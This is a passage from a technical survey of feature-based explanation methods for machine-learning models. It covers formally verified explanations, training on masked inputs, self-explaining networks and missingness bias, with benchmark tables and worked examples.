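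Dropping features one by one therefore always gives a subset-minimal global reason. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If $D$ is the empirical distribution of a dataset, it also does for any model that is fast to run, including a neural network. Finding a subset-minimal reason for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with an empirical distribution.

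The gap is even wider when the goal is to find the smallest possible set. If features are independent and the dataset has a fixed size, a simple algorithm finds a global contrastive reason whose size is at most the smallest possible size times a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows. For global sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how much the features interact. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any bounded factor unless P equals NP.

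The global result is useful for someone auditing a model, but someone refused a loan wants to know about one decision. The empirical distribution contains only real inputs, so no query is out-of-distribution, but few rows may match the fixed features. If every row has a unique customer number, fixing that number leaves only one row, so the prediction can't change. The customer number alone is then a perfect global sufficient reason, even if the model ignores it.

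## Verified explanations within a fixed distance of the input

Anchors can show that exceptions to a rule are rare among its samples, but it can't rule them out. A neural network verifier can. This is a program that takes a region of inputs, often an infinite one, and either proves that the prediction is the same throughout or finds an input where it changes. Large regions are usually too difficult, so most of these explanation methods ask only about inputs within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. A set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason within that distance if

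$$\forall z:\quad \max_{i \notin S} |z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

Researchers call such a set a distance-restricted or robust explanation. In an image whose brightness values run from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.05$ means that each pixel outside $S$ can independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.05. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original are called a "ball", although with this measure of distance they form a cube. With $\epsilon = 1$, the other features can take any value, as in the strict definition.

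*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* applied this idea to text, mainly by letting each word change into one of a few similar words. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, extended it to images, where the possible changes are continuous.

### Freeing one feature at a time

VeriX starts with every feature fixed at its original value and goes through them in order:

1. Free the next feature, in addition to those already free.
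2. Ask the verifier whether any change of at most $\epsilon$ to the free features can alter the prediction.
3. If not, leave the feature free. If so, fix it again and add it to the explanation.

In an example with nine features, the verifier finds a counterexample when VeriX frees feature 4, 5 or 8, so VeriX keeps these three as the explanation. Each counterexample is a nearby input with a different prediction, so VeriX also returns a counterfactual explanation for every feature it keeps.

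The result is subset-minimal. In the example, VeriX kept feature 5 because the verifier found a counterexample with features 1, 2, 3 and 5 free. Features 1 to 3 stay free until the end, so that counterexample would still exist if we freed feature 5 later. This argument does not extend to probabilistic reasons, where freeing another feature can raise the probability of the original prediction.

A subset-minimal explanation isn't always the smallest. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if $x_1 = 1$ or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, and we explain its "yes" for $(1,1,1)$ with $\epsilon = 1$. If we free $x_1$ first, we have to keep both $x_2$ and $x_3$. If we free $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, we keep only $x_1$. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but the first is twice as large. The $\Sigma_2^P$-completeness result of Barceló and colleagues suggests that finding the smallest explanation is much harder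 than finding a subset-minimal one.

VeriX therefore tries the least important features first. It ranks them by setting each pixel to zero or inverting its brightness, and measuring how the model's confidence changes. These altered images may well be out-of-distribution, but a misleading confidence change can only affect which subset-minimal explanation VeriX finds, not whether the guarantee holds. On 784-pixel MNIST images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order, compared with 294 with a random order.

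### What the verifier has to prove

The simplest verifiers calculate the range of values that each unit of the network can take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that, given the input $(0,1,1)$, scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To test whether features 2 and 3 are a sufficient reason, we let feature 1 vary from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ then lies between 3 and 5. Carrying these ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the network must still choose class 2.

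If they did overlap, we would learn nothing, because the calculation may include combinations of values that can't occur together. An exact verifier has to examine these cases. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know whether each unit's input is above or below zero, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But $n$ undecided units can have up to $2^n$ combinations, and exact verification is NP-hard. VeriX needs one such check for every feature.

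An incomplete verifier can save time by sometimes returning "unknown". VeriX then keeps the feature being tested fixed, so the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may no longer be minimal. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues cut the average time from 175 to 106 seconds with an incomplete verifier, but the explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels. On traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, where they used a tenth of the MNIST distance, the incomplete verifier gave slightly larger explanations and saved no time.

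### Larger networks

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX. It tries to free half of the features at once, and splits the group only if verification fails. It also ranks pixels by their worst possible effect within $\epsilon$, which gives smaller explanations. For a convolutional network on GTSRB, the average time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the average size from 569 to 356 pixels.

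Bassan and colleagues instead shrink the network by merging units that behave similarly. The merged network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails on the smaller network, they run the counterexample on the original. If the prediction changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, they restore some of the merged units and try again.

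This method finds the same explanation as the one-by-one procedure, but faster. The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds on an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 units, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. Both tests used a small distance, $\epsilon = 0.01$. Explanations grow quickly with $\epsilon$. On MNIST, increasing it from 0.007 to 0.012 raised the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels.

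*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once without choosing an order beforehand. It isn't safe to free every pixel that passes a separate test, because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the prediction together. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival, and frees a set of pixels only if their limits add up to less than the lead for every rival.

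Suppose the lead is 10 over one rival and 20 over another. Changing the first of three pixels can reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8, the second by up to 7 and 4, and the third by up to 3 and 3. Freeing the first and third can reduce the leads by at most 5 and 11, so both stay positive. Freeing the second as well would raise the limit for the first lead to 12, which is more than 10, so the second pixel stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the limits for a smaller region, in which only a certain number of further pixels may change, and often finds more pixels to free.

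The result is minimal only relative to these approximate limits, but a final run of VeriX+ can make it truly subset-minimal:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
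| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME is clearly faster, but it is less certain that its explanations are smaller. Wu and colleagues had reported average sizes of about 180 and 101 pixels for VeriX+ with the same $\epsilon$ and the same MNIST networks, both smaller than FAME's.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, a small ResNet that classifies 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 6 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. Oddly, the full procedure, which adds a final check of the remaining pixels, freed an average of only 241. In all three cases, the explanation contains more than half of the image.

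The largest networks are in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026). Their algorithm, FaVeX, starts each search for a counterexample from the result of the previous search and changes only the newly freed pixels. It also reuses the verifier's earlier case splits on smaller networks. Its average results on MNIST were:

| ReLU units | $\epsilon$ | Time per image | Pixels in the explanation |
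|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 255 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457 |

The last row averages only three images. The two larger networks also required a weaker kind of explanation. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard procedure on the largest network with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was included because the verifier had run out of time.

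FaVeX therefore puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries. This widens the search and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, 207 of the 457 pixels then had a counterexample and 249 remained undecided. De Palma and colleagues consider the 207 more informative. But a counterexample for a pixel may work only because the undecided pixels change too, so it doesn't prove that the explanation needs that pixel when the undecided ones are fixed. In one of their examples, FaVeX found a counterexample for a feature that the standard procedure had proved irrelevant.

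Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user name a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their verification method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake and finds the longest list, starting from the top, that can change by $\epsilon$ without causing it. The list is not a sufficient reason, because the listed pixels change while the others stay fixed.

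### Which inputs does the guarantee cover?

As with LIME's samples, an input close to the original isn't necessarily realistic. Most of the ball consists of the original image plus pixel noise that no camera would produce. The ball also excludes some realistic images. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right gives an ordinary image, but it can change pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, which puts the image far outside a ball with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

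Suppose, for example, that a network predicts a patient's risk from temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and blood pressure, all scaled from 0 to 1 so that the two temperatures are always equal. It predicts "high risk" if blood pressure is above 0.8 or if the two temperatures differ by more than 0.15. No training example could have corrected the second rule, because the two temperatures are equal in all of them.

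We want to explain its "low risk" for a patient with the values $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, using $\epsilon = 0.1$. The procedure frees blood pressure, which can't rise above 0.6. It then frees Celsius, which can't differ from Fahrenheit by more than 0.1. When it frees Fahrenheit as well, the verifier finds $(0.4, 0.6, 0.5)$, which the network classifies as high risk. The explanation is therefore "Fahrenheit".

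The guarantee is correct for every real patient in the ball, but the explanation is larger than necessary. Real patients have matching temperatures, so every real patient in the ball is low risk even if we fix nothing. Fahrenheit is in the explanation only because of a patient who can't exist, and offering that patient as a counterfactual explanation would be misleading. The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the ball. A real patient with values $(0.5, 0.5, 0.9)$ has the same Fahrenheit reading but is high risk.

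The same reasoning works for any model. Fixing the features in a sufficient reason guarantees the prediction throughout the ball, and therefore throughout its realistic part. But a feature is necessary only if freeing it allows a counterexample, and narrowing the ball to realistic inputs may remove that counterexample. A verified explanation therefore always contains a subset-minimal reason for the realistic part, possibly along with features that are no longer needed. Contrastive reasons carry over in the opposite direction. Features that can change the prediction within the realistic part can also change it within the ball, but a contrastive reason found in the ball may depend on unrealistic inputs.

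Wu and colleagues suggest choosing $\epsilon$ so that the counterexamples always come from the data distribution. In the example, no choice of $\epsilon$ achieves this and still gives a useful explanation. If $\epsilon$ is at most 0.075, the temperatures can't differ by more than 0.15, and the explanation is empty. At 0.35, blood pressure rightly enters the explanation, because 0.85 is a realistic value that changes the prediction. But both temperatures enter too, although blood pressure alone would be enough for real patients.

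The problem also arises in the published experiments of Bassan and colleagues, who used $\epsilon = 0.001$ for CIFAR-10 because their network was not very robust. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, so if the values run from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004. The original is then the only image in the ball that such a file could store, and no pixels need to be fixed to preserve the prediction for that image alone. Yet the average explanation had 308 pixels at the time limit.

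This affects how we should read comparisons with Anchors. Using the same small distances, Bassan and colleagues found that only 25% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. The other explanations fail the formal definition, but these percentages don't measure how often an anchor fails on realistic images. Wu and colleagues instead pasted the anchors onto other images from the same dataset. The prediction stayed the same through all 1,000 replacements for only 37 of 100 MNIST anchors and 15 of 100 GTSRB anchors. They list VeriX as 100% robust in the same comparison, but that figure refers to changes of at most $\epsilon$, so VeriX gives no guarantee for a new background either.

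Some of the counterexamples look meaningful. De Palma and colleagues used networks trained to resist small changes, and in one MNIST image the pixels with counterexamples trace a recognisable change from one digit to another. This encouraging result depends on how the network was trained. For other networks, we would need to restrict the ball. VeriX+ already excludes impossible brightness values, but excluding impossible combinations of them requires logical constraints or an out-of-distribution detector.

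## Training the model on inputs with features removed

The remedies described so far change the queries and leave the model as it is. In 2021 Hase and colleagues proposed the reverse: train the model on texts with words missing, so that such texts are familiar by the time anyone tries to explain its predictions. They called this Counterfactual Training. It alters fine-tuning, the stage at which a pre-trained language model such as BERT learns a particular task from labelled examples:

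1. Take a batch of training texts with their labels.
2. For each text, randomly choose to keep 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens.
3. Pick that many tokens at random and remove the others with the chosen replacement function.
4. Add this shortened copy to the batch with the same label as the full text, which doubles the size of the batch.
5. Update the model on the whole batch in the usual way.

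Ideally, the model would train on the same copies that explanation methods will query later. But a single explanation can take a thousand runs of the model, so generating explanations throughout training would take far too much computation. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last pass through the data. The explanations kept changing as the model learned, and the finished models sometimes had much the same explanation scores as ordinary models. This suggests that they had gained less robustness than models trained on random copies.

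### What the model should learn

The classifier that learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary shows why training on masked inputs could help. The MASK token never appeared in its training data, so the probability it gave MASK could be 0.50 or 0.90 depending on the random seed. Suppose 60% of the words in the dictionary are positive, and we add a masked copy of every word to the training data. MASK now has a positive label 60% of the time, so an output of 0.60 gives the lowest training loss. Classifiers trained from different seeds should all learn roughly this value, and the importance of "excellent" will be about $0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35$ in each of them.

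The same reasoning applies to longer texts. If $S$ is a random set of words to keep and $g(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$, the training loss on the copies is

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log g(y \mid x_S)\bigr]$$

The best possible $g(y \mid x_S)$ is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of the label given the words that remain. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove this for a similar training method in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. Frye and colleagues showed that if the model also predicts the true probabilities on full texts, $p(y \mid x_S)$ equals the conditional average of those predictions. Computing that average then takes only one run of the model.

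Real training falls short of this ideal. A text of 100 tokens has about 17 trillion subsets of ten tokens, and training covers only a few of them. The training copies also keep at most half of the tokens, whereas Hase and colleagues measured comprehensiveness at four levels, three of which keep 80 to 95 per cent.

### Five ways to remove a word

Before settling on a replacement function, Hase and colleagues compared five of them on ordinary models:

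- **Attention mask:** the network ignores the token, but the remaining tokens keep their positions.
- **MASK token:** the special token takes the place of the word.
- **Slicing out:** the word disappears and the gap closes.
- **Zero vector:** zeros replace the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.
- **Marginalisation:** the classifier's average output over ten fillings from a language model.

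They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SST-2 film reviews and on SNLI, which has the same sentence-pair task as e-SNLI. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured accuracy. Each removal function removes the same amount of text, so a difference in accuracy between functions should reflect how unusual the resulting input is for the model.

The attention mask and the MASK token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the MASK token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best function, which is surprising because it is meant to produce realistic text.

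The comparison was slightly unfair to marginalisation, though. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues made ten shortened copies of each text, with different words missing, and took the majority prediction. They made only one copy for marginalisation because it was more than ten times slower. When each copy loses 80% of its tokens, a given token has an 89% chance of surviving in at least one of ten copies, so the majority vote draws on most of the text while the marginalised prediction draws on a fifth. This probably explains some of the gap.

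Counterfactual Training made the choice of function much less important. Hase and colleagues applied it to BERT on SNLI with every function except marginalisation, which was too slow to use in training. Accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the largest reported difference between functions was 2.2 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80% of tokens removed. A model can evidently learn to treat almost any symbol as a sign of missing text if the symbol appears often enough in training.

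### Why the explanation scores got worse

Hase and colleagues then trained BERT on six datasets, with and without Counterfactual Training, and searched for the best explanations. Their most successful search starts from ten random sets of words, repeatedly swaps words in and out, and keeps a change if it improves the score. The table gives accuracy and the scores of the resulting explanations, all in percentage points. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

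| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, trained on copies | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, trained on copies | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 | 85.1 | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 | 73.8 | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 | 57.4 | −20.8 | −20.3 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 89.7 | 89.7 | −2.0 | −3.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
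| MultiRC | 69.0 | 67.8 | −10.2 | −9.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.3 | 49.3 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average. Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset, by as much as 25 points on BoolQ. Sufficiency got much worse on SNLI and changed little on most of the others.

Hase and colleagues think ordinary models get better scores because they behave erratically on unfamiliar texts, so a search that can try a thousand sets of words will find some that push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. On SNLI, the ordinary model was on average slightly more confident when given only the chosen words than when given the full text, which is why its sufficiency is negative. A model trained to handle missing words would reasonably be less confident when given only a few.

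It would therefore be a mistake to prefer the ordinary model because it looks easier to explain, but the new model's lower scores don't show that its explanations are better either. The method was meant to stop explanations from depending on the random seed, so the most direct test would be to compare the explanations of models trained from different seeds. Hase and colleagues used accuracy on shortened texts as a proxy for how familiar those texts were to the model.

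### Objections and replies

Counterfactual Training changes the model that people want explained. If a bank's existing model refused someone a loan, a newly trained model might be just as accurate but rely on different features, so explaining it would not explain the refusal. There is a similar objection to removing features and retraining. With Counterfactual Training, however, the bank can deploy the new model, so every later explanation will be about the model that makes the decisions. That answers the objection for developers who plan ahead, but doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

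A second difficulty is that the altered copies keep their original labels. If a copy of the review "not good" loses the word "not", the method still trains the model to classify "good" as negative. Hase and colleagues reply that the model's input has a MASK token where "not" used to be. An ideal model would treat the token as a sign of missing evidence and give a probability that reflects how often such texts are positive or negative. The model does learn to guess, but the conditional average requires a well-calibrated guess.

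This reply depends on the model being able to detect that a word is missing. If the method slices the word out, the copy is just "good", which could also be a complete review, so the model learns the wrong label for an ordinary text. Hase and colleagues nevertheless recommend slicing out as one of three suitable functions for Counterfactual Training, because it did about as well as the others in their tests.

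Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the method removes the influence of the random seed or the model prior. They expect it to reduce that influence because the model can now learn from data how to respond to missing words. Several other groups have worked on the same idea, and some tried to check what Hase and colleagues had to assume.

### Removing words from a language model's context

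Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, independently arrived at nearly the same training method for models that predict the next word. They wanted to find the smallest set of earlier words that still leads the model to the same prediction. Finding this set is NP-hard, so they start with only the word just before the prediction and repeatedly add the earlier word that most raises the probability of the original prediction, until that prediction is the most probable.

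Ordinary language models predict poorly when words are missing from their input. If GPT-2 is given only the word "the", at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the model on contexts with words missing.

If each token has an even chance of being kept during training, nearly all contexts from a 1,024-token text will keep about half of it. The probability of keeping fewer than ten tokens is below $10^{-284}$, yet good explanations are often about that short. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the full context half of the time. Otherwise, they chose a size uniformly at random and then a random set of tokens of that size.

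Another experiment used an artificial language in which the correct guess is known. Each text has 17 random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by the more common digit. If only three of the random digits are visible and all are 1, the correct probability that the majority is 1 is about 0.79. A model trained only on full texts gave probabilities that did not reflect this uncertainty, while a model trained with missing digits gave sensible ones. Both models did equally well on full texts.

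Fine-tuning the large version of GPT-2 took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not harm its predictions on ordinary text. It also improved the explanations. On 175 short passages with an irrelevant sentence in the middle, the average explanation shrank from 13.1 to 7.1 tokens, and the share that avoided the irrelevant sentence rose from 30% to 43%. In 40 cases where an exhaustive search was possible, the explanations were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones. Some of this improvement may come from changes in the model rather than better explanations, since a model trained on short contexts may need fewer words.

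### A separate evaluator, and explanations that encode the answer

Jethani and colleagues had earlier trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on inputs with random features missing. They used it only to grade explanations and left the original model unchanged. Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X's scores may not reflect how the original model works, because EVAL-X is a different network.

EVAL-X exposed a serious case of the problem Jacovi and Goldberg had described. When a selector that picks features is trained together with a predictor that sees only those features, the selector's choice can encode the answer. For example, it might keep the same pixel for every image of a 3 and a different pixel for every 7. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this kind of training never selects more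 than one feature.

L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image because its selector encoded the digit in the choice of pixel. EVAL-X was not trained with the selector, so it could not learn this code. It classified the same selections with 11.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, prevents the two networks from learning a shared code by training the predictor only on random selections of features. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank explanations from four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

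Counterfactual Training removes words at random from copies of the training inputs to avoid teaching the model to infer the answer from which words are missing. Using real explanations to choose the words would make the training inputs more like the later queries, but it could also introduce that risk.

### Checking whether the masked texts are familiar

Hase and colleagues inferred from accuracy that masked texts were no longer out of distribution for the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, added a statistical test of this. Their training method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch intact and masks the other half. It draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each masked text, so the model is also trained on texts with only a few words missing.

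Two sizes of RoBERTa trained with masked words on 16 datasets showed no loss of performance on ordinary texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger model sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial question-answering tasks. When every word was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the models trained with masking matched that baseline.

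The statistical test, MaSF, records the range of the network's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then measures how unusual a new text's activations are by comparison. Madsen and colleagues applied it to texts masked according to nine explanation methods, because removing the most important words differs from removing random ones. With masked fine-tuning, the test consistently gave no evidence that these texts were out-of-distribution, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data.

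Madsen and colleagues point out that a test like this can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar. The test also doesn't check the model's answer, so a text can produce ordinary activations and still receive a probability far from the true conditional average.

Madsen and colleagues then used the models with masked fine-tuning to grade explanations. They masked the words each explanation ranked highest and compared the fall in performance with that from masking random words. On SST-2, masking words one at a time to rank them scored 51.6, and a search that directly optimises the test score reached 56.4. Gradient-based methods, which measure the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, scored at most 31.8. As in the tests by Pham and colleagues, the highest-scoring methods remove words in the same way as the test does, so the ranking is weak evidence of explanation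 quality. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how the same explanations would score without masked fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for ordinary models.

### Networks that output their own reasons

A model trained with random masking still needs a separate method to explain its predictions. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, instead train a network to output a sufficient reason along with each prediction. They object that random masking gives no guidance on which features to remove or how many, and may remove the ones that matter.

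Their other motive is that small sufficient reasons are very hard to find afterwards. They prove the following for networks with ReLU units, where the task is to decide whether a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features exists:

| What replaces the other features | Finding a smallest reason | Guaranteeing a reason close to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
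| Random values | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard | NP-hard within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
| Any value in a range | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard within a factor of $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ |

Here $n$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is any positive number. The third row extends the result of Barceló and colleagues from yes/no inputs to continuous ones. The set of all $n$ features is a useless answer, but it is always sufficient and at most $n$ times the size of the smallest non-empty reason. The last column shows that, with a fixed baseline or random values, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better answer for every network unless P equals NP.

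Sufficient subset training, as Bassan and colleagues call their method, runs the network twice on each training input:

1. The first run outputs a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature.
2. The features with scores of at least 0.5 form the proposed reason $S$.
3. The method replaces all the other features and runs the network again.
4. It updates the network to reduce the total loss

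$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label. $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises the second run for departing from the prediction of the first, and $L_{\text{card}}$ is the sum of the feature scores, which keeps the reason small. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance between these terms. If $\xi$ is close to zero, nothing in training pushes the network to choose features carefully. On handwritten digits, it then selected half of the pixels. Bassan and colleagues believe this half is arbitrary and left over from the random starting weights, so the reason can be sufficient without being informative.

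Step 3 depends on what kind of reason the user wants. Baseline masking replaces the other features with zeros or MASK tokens. Probabilistic masking draws random values. Robust masking runs an adversarial attack, which changes the other features in small steps towards whatever most confuses the network, but by no more than 0.12 each. The table compares robust masking with three methods that search for reasons after ordinary training. Each cell gives the average share of the image in the reason, followed by the share of reasons that withstood the attack:

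| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.2%, 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% | 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.5%, 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |

The method is far faster because it produces the reason along with the prediction. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual, and more with adversarial attacks. On MNIST, the method gives the smallest and most reliable reasons. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it is a compromise between size and reliability. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

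On text, the method gave larger reasons than SIS, and on SNLI they were much more reliable. Its SNLI reasons contained 39% of the tokens and preserved the prediction 95.9% of the time when MASK tokens replaced the rest. Those from SIS contained 13% of the tokens and preserved the prediction 49.3% of the time. On IMDB film reviews, the two methods preserved the prediction about equally often (98.1% and 97.9%), and SIS gave slightly smaller reasons. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both datasets.

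These comparisons change the model and the explanation method at once. The three search methods explained ordinary networks, while the new method explained networks trained to keep their predictions under attack. A network that resists changes of 0.12 to every pixel needs hardly any pixels fixed to keep its prediction, so a very small reason may reflect the network's robustness more than which pixels it uses.

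The network may also have learned to encode the class in its choice of features, since the same training teaches it to choose features and to predict from them. With probabilistic masking on MNIST, the average reason contained only about five of the 784 pixels, yet 99.1% of predictions stayed the same when random values replaced all the others. Five pixels show very little of a digit's shape. In L2X, the position of a single pixel was enough to transmit the class, and something similar could be happening here. An independent evaluator such as EVAL-X could help to test this.

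### Certified, or usually right?

The reasons that these networks output are usually right but not guaranteed to be. The reliability figures are the shares of test inputs for which the attack failed to change the prediction, so at 80.9% on ImageNet it succeeded for about one image in five. Even the 99.3% on MNIST is an upper limit, because the attack may have missed counterexamples. The training also doesn't guarantee that a reason is minimal.

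The hardness theorems don't rule out a fast guess that is right most of the time, especially if training has shaped the network to make guessing easy.

The computation needed to check a guess depends on the kind of reason. With a fixed baseline, one more run of the network shows whether the reason is sufficient. With random values, a few dozen runs can give good statistical confidence, as they do for an anchor. Checking a robust reason requires a neural network verifier, and the verified explanations in the previous section were for networks much smaller than the ResNet-50 that Bassan and colleagues used for ImageNet. For smaller networks, a verifier could start from the learned reason and add features only where it finds a counterexample. That would turn a fast guess into a guaranteed reason, though only for the range of inputs that the verifier checks.

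### Another method with the same name

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a method with a different aim. It trains models to have counterfactual explanations that are plausible and actionable. For example, if a bank tells a rejected applicant what to change, the changed application should resemble those of people who repaid their loans, and it shouldn't require anything impossible, such as becoming younger.

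Counterfactual training alters some of the training inputs step by step until the model assigns them to another class. It rewards the model for scoring real members of that class above the altered inputs. It also trains the model on inputs from early in this process, when the changes are still small, with their original labels, which teaches it to resist adversarial attacks. If a feature such as age should stay fixed, the method ignores any implausibility that comes from leaving it unchanged, which pushes the model to rely more on other features.

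Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on nine datasets. The average distance between the explanations and real members of the target class fell significantly on seven of them, by 6% to 59%. With some features protected, the change needed to alter the prediction shrank by about 18% on average, but it grew by 18% on one credit dataset and by 35% on MNIST. The models also became more robust to adversarial attacks. The proof that protecting a feature makes the model relatively less sensitive to it covers only linear classifiers, with features that are normally distributed and uncorrelated within each class and have the same variances in every class.

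## Missingness bias in medical models: four remedies compared

Counterfactual Training retrains a model on masked inputs, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for anyone who can access only the model's outputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) try correcting the outputs instead. In one of their brain scans, blacking out irrelevant patches changes the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", so LIME would count those patches as evidence of a tumour.

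Predictions for other masked scans also shifted towards "healthy", even when the researchers left the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked. This kind of systematic shift, caused by how features are removed, is called missingness bias.

### Measuring the shift

Let $P(c)$ be the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $P'(c)$ the share of masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

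$$D_{\text{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_c P'(c) \ln \frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After masking, it labels 20 "tumour" and 80 "healthy". The missingness bias is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx -0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193$$

It would be zero if the frequencies had stayed the same.

Some of this shift may be correct, though. Suppose half of the scans contain a tumour, every tumour fits inside one patch, and a perfect model ignores whatever is masked. If we black out each patch with probability 1/2, half of the tumours disappear, and the model rightly labels 75% of the scans "healthy". Its missingness bias is 0.131, even though its predictions are the best possible from the visible patches. "Healthy" means no tumour, so hiding parts of a scan removes evidence against that label. The measure therefore mixes the effects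 of lost information and strange inputs, which Hooker and colleagues wanted to separate.

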